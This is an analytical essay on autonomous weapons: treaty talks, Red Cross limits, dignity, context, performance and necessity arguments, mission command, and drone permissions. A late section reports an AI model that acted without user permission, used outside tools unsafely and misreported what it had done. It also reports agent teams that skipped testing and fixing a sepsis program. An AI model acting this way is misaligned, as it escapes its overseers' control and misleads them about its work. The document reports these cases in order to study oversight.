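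Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate that delays a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Both descriptions are fair, because after more than ten years of talks the group now has a mandate to write an instrument, but the states that blocked a treaty in 2026 can block one again in 2028.

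The group can build on its recent work, which has used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase would probably be easier to keep in a voluntary text, since a government that dislikes it would risk less by accepting it.

Supporters could also write a treaty outside the convention, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could be stricter because no state would have a veto. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties, and their choices are among those that matter most for autonomous weapons.

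### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. In May 2021, the committee itself proposed two bans and a set of limits.

The first ban is on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This would probably rule out a weapon that keeps learning after its last test. The second is on autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. It applies however accurate the weapon is, because the objection is to letting a machine select a person for attack at all.

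The Red Cross would allow other autonomous weapons within limits:

- They should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or missiles.
- There should be limits on how long, how widely and on what scale they operate, so that people can exercise judgment and control over a specific attack.
- Armed forces should use them only in certain situations, for example where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
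- People should supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

Under these rules, a navy could keep Phalanx if it used the gun on the open sea, against missiles, with a crew ready to switch it off. A radar-hunting drone would be harder to justify because, although military radars are legitimate targets by nature, the drone might find one beside a block of flats after losing its radio link. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia would break nearly every limit if the Ukrainian investigators are right about how they worked.

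The American directive also allows Phalanx, which it exempts from senior review. The directive differs most from the Red Cross proposal on drones that select individual soldiers as targets. Three officials could approve such a drone under the directive after testing, but the proposal would ban it whatever the tests showed.

### Rules for augmented soldiers

Directive 3000.09, NSPM-11 and the Red Cross proposal do not mention augmented soldiers. Some of the directive's rules could still apply to a headset or smart sight if it is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Under those rules, the display must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show which actions are theirs and which are the system's. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

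Even those rules would not cover many headsets. The directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, as well as unguided munitions such as ordinary bullets. If a headset outlines a person in a doorway as hostile and the soldier shoots with a standard rifle, software has helped select a human target, but the directive probably applies to neither the headset nor the bullet.

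## Which decisions should stay with a person?

There are two reasons for wanting a person to approve a strike. The person might catch a mistake, in which case a machine that made fewer mistakes could take over. Or it might be wrong to kill anyone unless another person has decided to, however accurate the machine is. Heyns (2017) separates these into the questions "Can they do it?" and "Should they do it?", and observes that most discussions of autonomous weapons consider only the first.

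### Dignity: a person must decide on every killing

The strictest case for human approval comes from a philosopher of technology who co-founded the scholars' group ICRAC. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that nobody may take a life without an informed and considered human decision about it, in every single use of force. His argument has roughly four premises:

1. A killing is arbitrary, and so violates the right to life, unless somebody has judged it to be justified in the circumstances.
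2. That judgment involves interpreting the law for a particular case and weighing lives against military aims, which no fixed set of rules can do.
3. Only a responsible agent may make the judgment. A general can pass the authority down to a lieutenant because the lieutenant is responsible too.
4. A machine is not a responsible agent.

A commander therefore can't pass the decision to a machine, however accurate it is. Asaro accepts that software might one day tell civilians from fighters better than any soldier can, but he would then have soldiers use it for advice.

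Christof Heyns made a similar argument in his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. If it is inherently wrong for machines to decide whom to kill, he wrote, nothing else can justify letting them, even proof that they would save lives overall. This objection would apply to killing enemy fighters as well as civilians. He thought a human being should have to take responsibility for each life lost, and that machines, which "lack morality and mortality", should not have the power to decide whether people live or die. He also worried that a machine built to meet the legal minimum would never show the mercy that soldiers sometimes do.

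But armies have long killed people whom nobody considered individually. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it. Heyns himself notes that the law of war lets commanders target people by status or conduct, without identifying anyone in particular as a threat. It is hard to see how the shelled soldier was shown more respect than a soldier killed by an autonomous drone. The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker could find no convincing explanation of how autonomous weapons would violate dignity (*The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, The Strategy Bridge, 2018).

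Asaro could reply that the gunner's commander at least decided that killing whoever was in the trench was justified, whereas nobody makes such a decision about a man a drone finds in a street three hours after launch. This is a good reply, but it weakens his conclusion. If a decision about a trench is enough, then perhaps so is a decision to send an autonomous drone at the same trench five minutes from now. The argument then rules out only machines that find victims nobody had in mind, which is less than Asaro wants to ban.

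Baker further objects that armies will probably prefer weapons that a person can also fly by remote control, so outsiders often won't know whether a particular death violated someone's dignity. But he concedes that a peeping Tom whom nobody catches still violates his victim's privacy, so this objection shows that a ban would be hard to enforce, not that it is mistaken. He also considers dignity a recent and distinctly Western idea, and notes that China's written submissions to the UN talks included essentially all of the Red Cross's objections except the one about dignity. Chengeta's *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* offers an answer to the charge that dignity is Western by applying *ubuntu*, an African notion of humanity that he traces to pre-colonial Zimbabwe, to the same weapons.

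Autonomous weapons may also harm the people who use them. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous killing dehumanises both users and targets, because routine and official authorisation erode moral restraint. This would be a concern even if being killed by a machine were no worse for the victims than being killed by a person. But it would apply equally to staff who approve long lists of targets, so it isn't specific to weapons that fire without approval.

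### Context: it depends on the target and the place

The US government asks for "appropriate" levels of human judgment as a way to keep the use of force lawful and in line with the commander's intent. How much human involvement this takes depends on how likely the machine is to go wrong and how much damage it would do. Both vary with the target, the place, the time available and the risk to one's own side, so any single required level would be too strict for some weapons and too lax for others. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre reached a similar view by studying the weapons that armed forces already use.

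Baker finds it easy to doubt that an autonomous weapon could lawfully pick out individual fighters in a crowded city, but can much more readily imagine one defending a ship against strike aircraft. In 2013, Heyns accepted that a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might meet legal standards. He contrasted it with one that has to distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in ordinary clothes.

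Heyns later explained that empty surroundings help so much because whoever chose the place has already dealt with the question of which civilians might get hurt, not because the machine judges any better there. That person therefore exercises control from what Heyns calls the "wider loop".

Critics can object that "appropriate" sets no minimum. An official who wants a weapon in service will tend to describe its context favourably, and can always try a slightly less favourable context next. Asaro warns that a series of small steps, none of which seems too awful, can lead to an outcome nobody would have agreed to. The context can also change after launch. For example, an empty road may fill with refugees, and nobody may be able to call off the attack.

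Supporters can answer by turning the context into limits the commander sets in advance, such as one kind of target, within one area on the map, for 20 minutes. An investigator can check whether the commander set such limits and whether the weapon kept to them. The limits deal fairly well with changing surroundings if the time is short. They do less about the official who wants the weapon, because that official's colleagues will usually set them. But Asaro relies on context too, since he would let a treaty consider exemptions for borderline cases such as anti-missile defences and reactive armour, which explodes outwards to weaken an incoming round.

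### Performance: whoever harms fewer civilians should decide

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin begins his argument with the failings of human soldiers. He has proposed an "ethical governor", a program that encodes the law of war and the commander's orders as constraints and blocks any action that would break them.

Autonomous weapons might protect civilians better than soldiers do, even if the weapons aren't wise. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot at once to survive. A robot can go closer and fire only after somebody fires at it, because losing a robot is acceptable. It also doesn't act out of anger or revenge. If the purpose of the law is to protect civilians, and machines protect them better, armies should prefer machines. The UN Human Rights Council report mentions the view that armies might even have a duty to do so, much as some human rights groups have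 argued that armies with "smart" bombs should use them.

Asaro replies that this comparison leaves out a third option. An army could give the better software to a soldier as an adviser and have that soldier work by remote control, far from the danger that causes panic. The army would then get most of the machine's accuracy, and a person would still make the decision.

Whether that works depends on how often the person wrongly overrules the machine, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers at checkpoints wrongly kill ten civilians a year and that armed robots would kill four. If soldiers advised by the robots' software would also kill four, the two sides have no reason to disagree. But if they would kill seven, because they sometimes reject good advice, then leaving the decision to a person means three more deaths a year than using the robots. Heyns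 and Asaro would have to accept those deaths, and Arkin's supporters would not. More data about the machines wouldn't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what a human decision is worth.

The argument is mostly hypothetical for now, because nobody has published figures showing that autonomous weapons harm fewer civilians than soldiers do in comparable fighting. *Crimes of Dispassion* criticises supporters for relying on an idealised picture of how armies would use these weapons.

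Heyns would also require a machine to perform better than the average soldier. Fellow soldiers usually judge those accused of wrongdoing and tend to be lenient, so a machine that only had to match people would be held to a low standard. Even a very accurate machine makes some mistakes, and it is still unclear who should answer for them.

### Necessity: an army may do what it must to avoid losing

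The last position is about the enemy. It runs as follows:

1. The side that decides faster has a large advantage and may win because of it.
2. Waiting for human approval makes an army slower than an enemy who doesn't wait.
3. Losing to an aggressor would be worse than letting machines kill without approval.
4. An army may therefore delegate whatever it must to avoid defeat.

Thomas Adams predicted in 2001 that faster battles might leave militaries little choice but to hand many decisions to machines. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, build on his prediction and add that people who fight in a just cause have strong ethical reasons to field as powerful a force as possible.

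An obvious objection is that this reasoning would excuse almost anything. An army could defend poison gas in the same way if gas would win the war, and both sides usually think their cause is just. Asaro also thinks it "pernicious" to call autonomous weapons inevitable, because that makes a ban look pointless before anyone has tried it. Speed is dangerous too. He compares autonomous weapons to the automated trading that helped knock about 1,000 points off the Dow Jones share index in May 2010. Two armies' machines could similarly escalate a clash that neither government wanted to escalate.

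Those who argue from necessity can reply that armies won't keep following a rule that makes them lose wars. Baker quotes the scholar Valerie Morkevičius, who argues that armies are more likely to obey rules that "reflect the ways wars are fought and won". This is a good reason not to ban automatic missile defences, but it justifies much less delegation than some of its supporters want. An army has to show that it *must* delegate, and attackers usually have more time to decide than defenders do. An army that is only short of operators could train more of them instead of delegating.

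### The same three weapons under each position

Much of the disagreement comes down to five facts about how an army uses a weapon:

- **Person or object.** This matters most to people who argue from dignity, since nobody owes respect to a missile.
- **Attack or defence.** A defender can more easily claim to have had no choice.
- **Crowded or empty surroundings.** In empty ones, even a bad mistake may hurt no one.
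- **Reversibility.** An operator can call some weapons back, and a radar that somebody jams by mistake will work again tomorrow. A dead person can't be brought back.
- **How long the permission lasts.** What the commander knew at launch becomes less reliable with every hour the weapon spends searching.

The table applies the four positions to three weapons and asks whether each weapon may fire without a person approving the attack.

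| | Gun against incoming drones | Loitering munition hunting radars | Drone searching a town for fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Context | Yes, with a crew supervising | Yes, in empty areas and for a short time | No |
| Performance | Yes, if it wrongly shoots down fewer aircraft than a crew would | Yes, if it harms fewer bystanders than other ways of destroying radars | Only with evidence that nobody has yet |
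| Necessity | Yes | Yes, if slower methods would fail | Rarely |

The gun is the easy case because it shoots at objects in defence, its crew can switch it off, and it may have only seconds to work. If a helicopter with people on board flies into range, the reasons for allowing the gun may no longer lead to the same answer. Asaro would want a person to decide, while someone who cares only about performance would ask whether the gun or the crew is better at recognising helicopters.

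The radar hunter causes the most disagreement, even among people who argue from dignity. It aims at a machine that often has a crew. Asaro's rule covers the lives at stake in each use of force, so on a strict reading it requires human approval. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* calls for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, which might not cover a weapon that targets radar signals.

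This weapon's performance is also hard to judge. Military radar signals are fairly distinctive, so the weapon may seldom attack the wrong kind of object, but the signal carries no information about whether civilians are nearby. The right comparison is with whatever the army would have used instead. If that is a bomb aimed at the radar's location the day before, and the radar has since moved, the autonomous weapon could well be safer. The argument from necessity is strongest against radars that transmit briefly and drive away, in places where jamming keeps an operator from approving the attack in time.

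All five facts count against the drone in the town. It attacks people, in a crowd, for hours, and its mistakes are permanent. It also has to make a very difficult legal judgment from what its sensors pick up. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection from attack, and Asaro sets out the Red Cross's three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause that harm directly, and must have the specific purpose of helping one side against the other. Heyns points out that a man with a gun may be a hunter or a police officer, and that a fighter may be trying to surrender.

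The task is easier if the drone is looking for one particular commander's face, but it still has to judge who is standing beside him. Heyns argues that in this case the programmer who chose the commander made the distinction, so the machine isn't fully autonomous, although this may no longer hold if the drone attacks long after launch.

Nobody has a good argument today for letting such a drone roam a town, but some of the objections would not last. Good enough test results would persuade those who care about performance, and probably many who care about context. A commander whose enemy had already released thousands of these drones would argue that using them was necessary. Only people who object on grounds of dignity would still refuse, whatever the tests showed or the enemy did.

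### What the public accepts

In the nine-country survey of January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked people to rate how appropriate each military use of AI was, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). These are the average ratings in five of the countries for the three uses that involve lethal force.

| | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI suggests attack options during combat | AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention |
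|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |

Ratings drop most when the system acts without a human. American ratings are nearly the same for systems that find targets and systems that suggest attacks, but half a point lower for the system that acts alone. Even so, Britain is the only one of the nine countries where that system scored below 4, the middle of the scale.

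This is odd, because people in the same survey agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Average agreement was 6.13 out of 7 in Britain, 6.05 in the United States and 5.49 in China. The wording of the question is probably part of the reason. It described a defence system that destroys enemy units on a battlefield, which is much closer to the gun than to the drone in the town. Jungherr and colleagues think principled opposition would have had more influence on the answers if they had asked about an offensive weapon.

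Opposition on principle predicted lower ratings for the fully autonomous system, but a belief that AI benefits society predicted higher ratings about four times as strongly. Across all six uses together, principled opposition barely predicted ratings.

The averages may also overstate support, because people who opposed lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to give no rating. In France, 28.5% of people said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. The survey also predates the war in Iran and the strike on the school in Minab.

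Overall, the ratings fit the context argument best, since people distinguish between uses of military AI and don't reject it outright. The ratings can't show how people would choose between dignity and performance, because none of the questions gave the number of civilians each option would kill.

### When the machine gives the orders

Sparrow and Henschke think that in many future teams machines will delegate work to people, rather than the reverse.

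Scharre described the ideal team as a centaur, with a human head directing a powerful animal body. Sparrow and Henschke expect more minotaurs, which have a bull's head and a human body, mainly because AI has advanced faster than robotics. Software can already identify and rank targets, but robots still struggle to cross mud, load a gun or clear a building. Where only one half of the team can be a machine, the machine will therefore do the thinking and people will do the physical work.

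They find the pattern in civilian work such as Amazon's warehouses, where software decides what to fetch and from where, and workers fetch it. The workers couldn't do the job without the software, because it stores goods wherever that saves time. A military version would be a gun that soldiers tow and load while a computer allocates its targets. Ukraine had reportedly taken significant steps in this direction by 2022.

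Soldiers can come to treat software's advice as orders without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose an infantry squad's software uses data from drones and sensors that the soldiers can't see for themselves. A soldier who ignores its warnings puts the others at risk, so the squad gradually stops treating the advice as optional. And if teams that follow the software win more often, armies will have a reason to encourage this.

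The argument from robotics is based on what robots could do in 2023, and it weakens as they improve. It applies least in the air, where Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge that machines already cope well. Warehouses are also an imperfect model for war, because nobody there is trying to deceive the software. Sparrow and Henschke don't think an AI general is feasible yet, because military simulations represent real units and terrain too poorly for software to learn from them.

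There are two serious moral objections to letting AI command soldiers. Kant held that people must never treat others merely as tools, and it is hard to see how a machine could show a soldier that respect. The republican tradition in political philosophy holds that people are unfree if they live under arbitrary power, and a machine's power may always be arbitrary because it can't take part in giving and answering reasons. But human commanders also send soldiers to their deaths for a larger purpose, often without explaining why, and volunteers accepted this when they enlisted. Conscripts did not, so this reply is weaker for the many armies that use them.

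Labels such as "human in the loop" are of little use for describing a team like this. If software sends a squad to a building and marks a man on the second floor as hostile, and a soldier shoots him with a rifle, the human is in the loop in the strictest sense, because no weapon fired by itself. Yet the software chose the building and the man. A proper description of the team would also include who set the goal and whether the soldier could have refused it.

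Sparrow and Henschke suspect that some existing weapons are already minotaurs. One example is C-RAM, an American radar-guided gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. Army doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, and Scharre presents it as a model centaur. Sparrow and Henschke argue that if the operator is unlikely ever to contradict the machine, the machine is really in charge. That doesn't quite follow because, as with the twenty targets approved in ten minutes, constant agreement may only mean that the system is accurate.

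The answer also depends on who counts as part of the team. A squad that takes its orders from software may belong to a company under a human captain, who can change the software's goals or switch it off. The captain is then in charge of the software, but the soldiers who take its orders are not.

Sparrow and Henschke argue that if it is wrong to let machines tell people what to do, it is difficult to see how it could be permissible to let them kill people. An army that lets an autonomous drone kill people in a town would therefore struggle to explain to its soldiers why a machine may not order them there.

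## How can authority be delegated to a machine and taken back?

Armies already have a method for handing decisions to subordinates, called mission command. A superior sets out what to achieve and why, how much risk to accept and which limits to respect, then lets subordinates decide how to do it. The method originated in the Prussian army about 150 years ago, and NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy.

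The commander's intent is the central part of such an order. It briefly states the operation's purpose, method and desired end state. Suppose a lieutenant has to hold a bridge until noon so that a convoy can cross, but the convoy finds another crossing at ten. A lieutenant told only to "hold until noon" will keep losing soldiers to defend a bridge the convoy no longer needs, while one who knows the purpose can leave early. Australian doctrine calls this kind of independent action disciplined initiative and treats it as a duty.

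### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues want to command machines in a similar way. They argue that meaningful human control requires a person to watch the machine and be able to intervene, which takes time and a radio link that an enemy can jam. They propose "meaningful human command", in which the commander gives the machine an intent and a set of limits, and the machine acts on its own within those limits.

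They took the term from the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt. Her chapter, also titled *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023), addresses the problem that people can't properly supervise machines that are too numerous, too fast or too slow. An undersea drone that crosses an ocean at a few knots is hard to watch because almost nothing happens. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. Commanders, lawyers and engineers would write the directive before the mission and rehearse it in simulations that slow down fast machines and speed up slow ones, so that people can follow each decision.

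Devitt acknowledges that the medical evidence is discouraging. Advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but a lot of research has failed to link them to the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and patients and doctors can't discuss every possibility. Devitt replies that an army can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine can't change its mind about the agreement. This is a good argument for narrow directives, but a weak one for sending a machine into a crowded town, which is at least as unpredictable as a hospital ward.

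Devitt's directive also differs from mission command in that orders for machines would have to be more detailed than orders for people, with many more options and decision paths worked out beforehand. Mission command, by contrast, spread because detailed plans tend to fail in battle. Devitt mentions a phased plan that nearly led to disaster for British forces at Goose Green in the Falklands War.

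### The wounded soldier and the fallen tree

Hepworth and colleagues explain their approach with a fictional story. A soldier needs urgent surgery, but enemy air defences rule out air evacuation, so the commander puts the soldier on an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly covered by trees. The commander orders the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and to notify them and recommend what to do if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time.

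Dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down. This adds 2 to 3%, which is within its authority. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which doesn't get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

Hepworth and colleagues consider this good mission command because the detour served the purpose of the mission. But the order had no instruction for what to do if nobody answered, and when nobody did, the vehicle carried on. That is easy to accept for an ambulance, since waiting might kill the patient. If an armed drone went 7% beyond its boundary to reach a target, it would be striking somewhere nobody had checked.

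Devitt's directive would not allow this, because the machine couldn't deviate from the actions the commander authorised. Devitt's rule is better for weapons, because a commander can't be sure what they have approved if a drone can reinterpret its boundary. The drawback is that a drone that sticks to its boundary may lose a target.

### Which principles of mission command can a machine meet?

Hepworth and colleagues rated machines against six principles of mission command and compared the results with Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army.

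| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

They base the higher ratings largely on the story of the ground vehicle. Because the story's writers decided what the vehicle could do, the story can illustrate how the principles would look in a machine but isn't evidence that a real machine meets them.

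Some of the ratings also depend on using words in a weaker sense. "Shared understanding" here means that the machine has a working model of the mission and that the commander has good reason to rely on it. Hepworth and colleagues point out that researchers have only measured how well people understand machines, and that nobody has defined the machine's side of shared understanding. A machine can calculate a risk, but an officer who accepts one must also answer for the result.

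### Intent and accountability

Critics object that a machine can't understand what a commander wants and can't be punished for getting it wrong. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a machine doesn't need human understanding to act on a commander's intent. Engineers and commanders can shape its decisions with constraints and preferences that reflect the legal, ethical and military considerations that guide the commander, even if no one can predict each action.

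This works only for things that someone has turned into data the machine can use. A machine in the lieutenant's place at the bridge could leave early if its software tracked the convoy. But if the two sides announced a ceasefire over loudspeakers and nobody had programmed the machine to recognise one, it would go on fighting. A human lieutenant would understand the announcement without preparation.

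On accountability, they reply that a machine's deployment always results from a chain of human decisions, so people are always responsible. Military units already have rules for holding commanders to account for what they delegate. That is true, but when a captain delegates to a lieutenant, the lieutenant also becomes answerable and has a personal reason to refuse a bad order. When a captain delegates to a machine, no second person becomes answerable. The person who signs the permission therefore needs to know more about what will happen than a captain who sends a trusted lieutenant. Devitt makes a similar point by comparing the commander to a patient whose doctors gave misleading information, since neither one's signature amounts to a free decision.

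### A written permission for six drones

Devitt lists nine things a directive might contain, including the machine's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out, the commander's attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. For an attack, the limits are the most important part.

In the following invented example, a captain sends two scout drones and four armed drones to find rocket launchers in a valley that civilians have left. A lieutenant supervises them.

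| Part of the permission | What the captain writes |
|---|---|
| Area | A box 4 km by 3 km, with no strikes within 500 m of the village on its southern edge |
| Time | 06:00 to 06:40 |
| Target type | Two named models of rocket launcher and nothing else |
| Number of engagements | Three |
| Ask first | If there are people on foot or other vehicles within 100 m of the launcher |
| If the link fails | Finish a dive that has already begun, start no new attack, hold for three minutes, then return |
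| Return at once | If the lieutenant orders it, after the third attack, or if a scout sees civilian traffic on the valley road |
| Records | Video, position, software version and confidence score for each attack, sent before the drone hits |

At 06:12 a scout finds a launcher standing alone inside the box, and an armed drone destroys it while the lieutenant watches. At 06:20 the scouts find another launcher 300 metres from the village. The drones are not allowed to attack it, so they report its position. At 06:27 they find a launcher with two people beside it and send the lieutenant a request to strike. The lieutenant sees them loading rockets on the video and approves it. At 06:33 an armed drone loses its link, circles until 06:36 and flies home. The permission ends at 06:40 with one engagement unused, and the other drones return even if they can see another launcher.

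The lieutenant was on the loop for the strike at 06:12 and in the loop for the one at 06:27. Under Directive 3000.09, the whole team would count as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon because the captain chose types of launcher rather than particular launchers. The captain could send the team only if senior officials had already approved it for this kind of mission.

The cap on engagements limits the damage however bad the software is. If the software mistakes every tractor for a launcher, the drones can still attack only three of them. The time limit takes authority back even when the enemy is jamming the radio, because it needs only a working clock, while a recall order has to reach the drones. The captain could also make the permission lapse unless the lieutenant renews it every ten minutes.

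How long a permission should last depends on how fast the facts behind it can change. If the nearest civilians are 10 kilometres away and can drive at 30 kilometres an hour, they could reach the valley in 20 minutes. A 40-minute permission would be too long unless somebody watched the road, which is why the captain added that condition.

### When a permission goes stale

In Just Security's example of the tanks that scatter, the sighting is 20 minutes old when the brigade launches its swarm. If tanks drive across country at 20 kilometres an hour, each could by then be 6.7 kilometres from the original sighting, anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. After five minutes, the circle would have covered only about 9 square kilometres, because its area grows with the square of the delay.

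The commander approved an attack on a group of tanks in one place, but the tanks have since scattered. According to Just Security, letting the swarm hunt for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the approval. If the swarm then violated the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible.

The commander could prevent this by making the approval depend on the facts that justified it. For example, the swarm might attack only if it finds at least six tanks within 500 metres of each other, and only within ten minutes of the last confirmed sighting. Otherwise it would send back pictures and ask for a decision. The commander could also keep a scout drone over the formation from the first sighting, so that the swarm can identify the original tanks wherever they go.

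An enemy who learns about the first rule will scatter at the first sign of a drone, and some tanks will escape while the commander considers a new request. The commander could avoid this by approving attacks on any tank of that model in the area, but this much broader permission would require the brigade to check the whole area for civilians, not just the surroundings of one formation.

### Changing the amount of autonomy during a mission

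Adjustable autonomy allows the division of work between person and machine to change during a mission. Researchers call a system adaptable if the person makes the change and adaptive if the machine does, for example when it detects that the operator is overloaded.

*Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman) favours adaptable systems and bases its design on a sports team's playbook. A coach can call a play with a single word because the players already know their roles and can adjust to the other team. Similarly, a supervisor could tell a drone team to "search the valley" and leave the rest to the software, or could decide which drone covers which part and what route it flies. For the supervisor to delegate at any level, people and machines must share a model that breaks each task into smaller ones. The amount of automation is then defined by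 a list of who may do what for each task. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) had earlier applied the idea to people who each direct several vehicles.

Miller and Parasuraman expect better situation awareness, a more balanced workload and better overall performance. The prototype they describe for planning drone missions shows that engineers can build such an interface, but not how many bad strikes its users would prevent. Adjusting the machine also adds work. In Cummings and Mitchell's four-drone experiment, the operators who struggled most were those who became absorbed in improving the schedule.

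Delegation saves effort only if the supervisor doesn't have to follow everything the machine does. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, therefore argues that the terms of the delegation should determine what the machine reports. The captain in the example needs to hear about a launcher near the village, but not about every turn a scout makes.

Militaries can also set autonomy thresholds, conditions at which a decision passes from person to machine or back. A ship's gun might need approval for each shot until five objects approach at once, and then fire by itself. An enemy who discovers this could send five cheap decoys as a friendly helicopter returns, and the gun might fire at the helicopter without the crew's approval. It is safer to let authority return to the crew automatically but require a person to hand it to the machine, except where the crew would have no time to do so.

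### Hold, return or continue

An army must decide before launch what a machine will do if it loses contact. The table separates two very different meanings of "continue".

| Response to a lost link | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The link may come back, and nothing happens in the meantime | The drone drains its battery and is easy to shoot down |
| Return | The delegation ends | A jammer is enough to defeat the drone, and its flight home may reveal the launch site |
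| Finish an attack on a target a person chose | Jamming can't save the target | Nobody can stop the attack if a civilian appears |
| Look for new targets | The mission goes on despite the jamming | The machine chooses whom or what to attack, and nobody can veto it |

Holding works only while the battery lasts. If a drone can fly for 40 minutes, has flown for 15 and needs another 15 to get home, it can wait for 10 at most. Many loitering munitions can't land safely, so for them "return" would mean crashing in an empty place the commander has chosen beforehand.

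The best response depends on how much harm inaction would do. There was a strong reason for the vehicle carrying the wounded soldier to continue. There usually isn't one for a drone hunting launchers, because the army can send another later. Finishing a dive at a target a person has already chosen, as in Operation Spiderweb, is easier to defend.

Armies will still be tempted to let drones look for new targets after losing contact. If drones turn back instead, the enemy can protect a whole area with jammers, and the more it invests in jammers, the more attacks will fail. Cables and better radios reduce the temptation somewhat while keeping the human veto.

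### Do AI agents stay within their authority?

All of this assumes that the machine does only what it is permitted to do. The best recent evidence on this comes from AI agents, which are programs that use a language model and software tools to carry out long tasks.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It would go ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe, and it wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. These faults make each other worse, because a supervisor who relies on the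 model's account may never learn that it exceeded its authority.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem in teams of agents. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible on the data the agents had, so they had to choose between safety and cost. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight others.

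With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. Two less capable models had gaps of around 35 points, and the two least capable had gaps of 5 points or less. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone, or in one team task, is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave in another team.

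Diffusion of responsibility seems to be the main cause in the sepsis task. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed harm they were less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and attempted repairs statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but for much less in the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews, even reviews that focused on safety, did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety document and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work.

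GPT-6.1 Astra did more than its users had authorised. The agents in these teams had a different problem, because they kept so closely to their own parts that nobody looked after the whole task. A drone team could fail in the same way even if each drone obeyed its limits. Four drones might each check that their own target is lawful, while none checks whether together they would block the only road out of a town. The captain's permission should therefore name the person responsible for the combined effect and give that person the power to stop all the drones.

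This evidence applies only partly to weapons. A small drone that recognises vehicles and follows a flight plan has no outside tools, and engineers can enforce its boundary with a separate program that the targeting software can't change. Agents are more like planning software at a headquarters, or a future machine that takes spoken orders, like the ground vehicle in the story. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models, on office and software tasks with no enemy trying to deceive them. War would probably make some of these problems worse, but the 59-point gap doesn't measure how often a drone team would fail.

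### Keeping oversight real as delegation grows

Armies need evidence before they give a machine more authority, and a short test provides very little. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. At that confidence level, it takes about 300 flawless trials to show that the rate is under 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is under 0.1%.

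Those figures apply only to conditions like the ones in the trials. Devitt describes a sensor that identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence. That confidence level may be reliable in normal light, but the "truck" could be a decoy made of cardboard wheels, or fog could make every vehicle look like a truck. Realistic trials therefore need bad weather, decoys, jamming and a team trying to deceive the machine.

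An army could then release authority in stages. It might start by using the launcher-hunting drones only to propose targets, while analysts check each proposal against other sources. After enough correct proposals, the drones could attack targets that the lieutenant approves. Only much later could they attack within a box under supervision. The analysts' independent check is essential because a lieutenant with automation bias would also approve wrong proposals, making the drones' record look better than it is.

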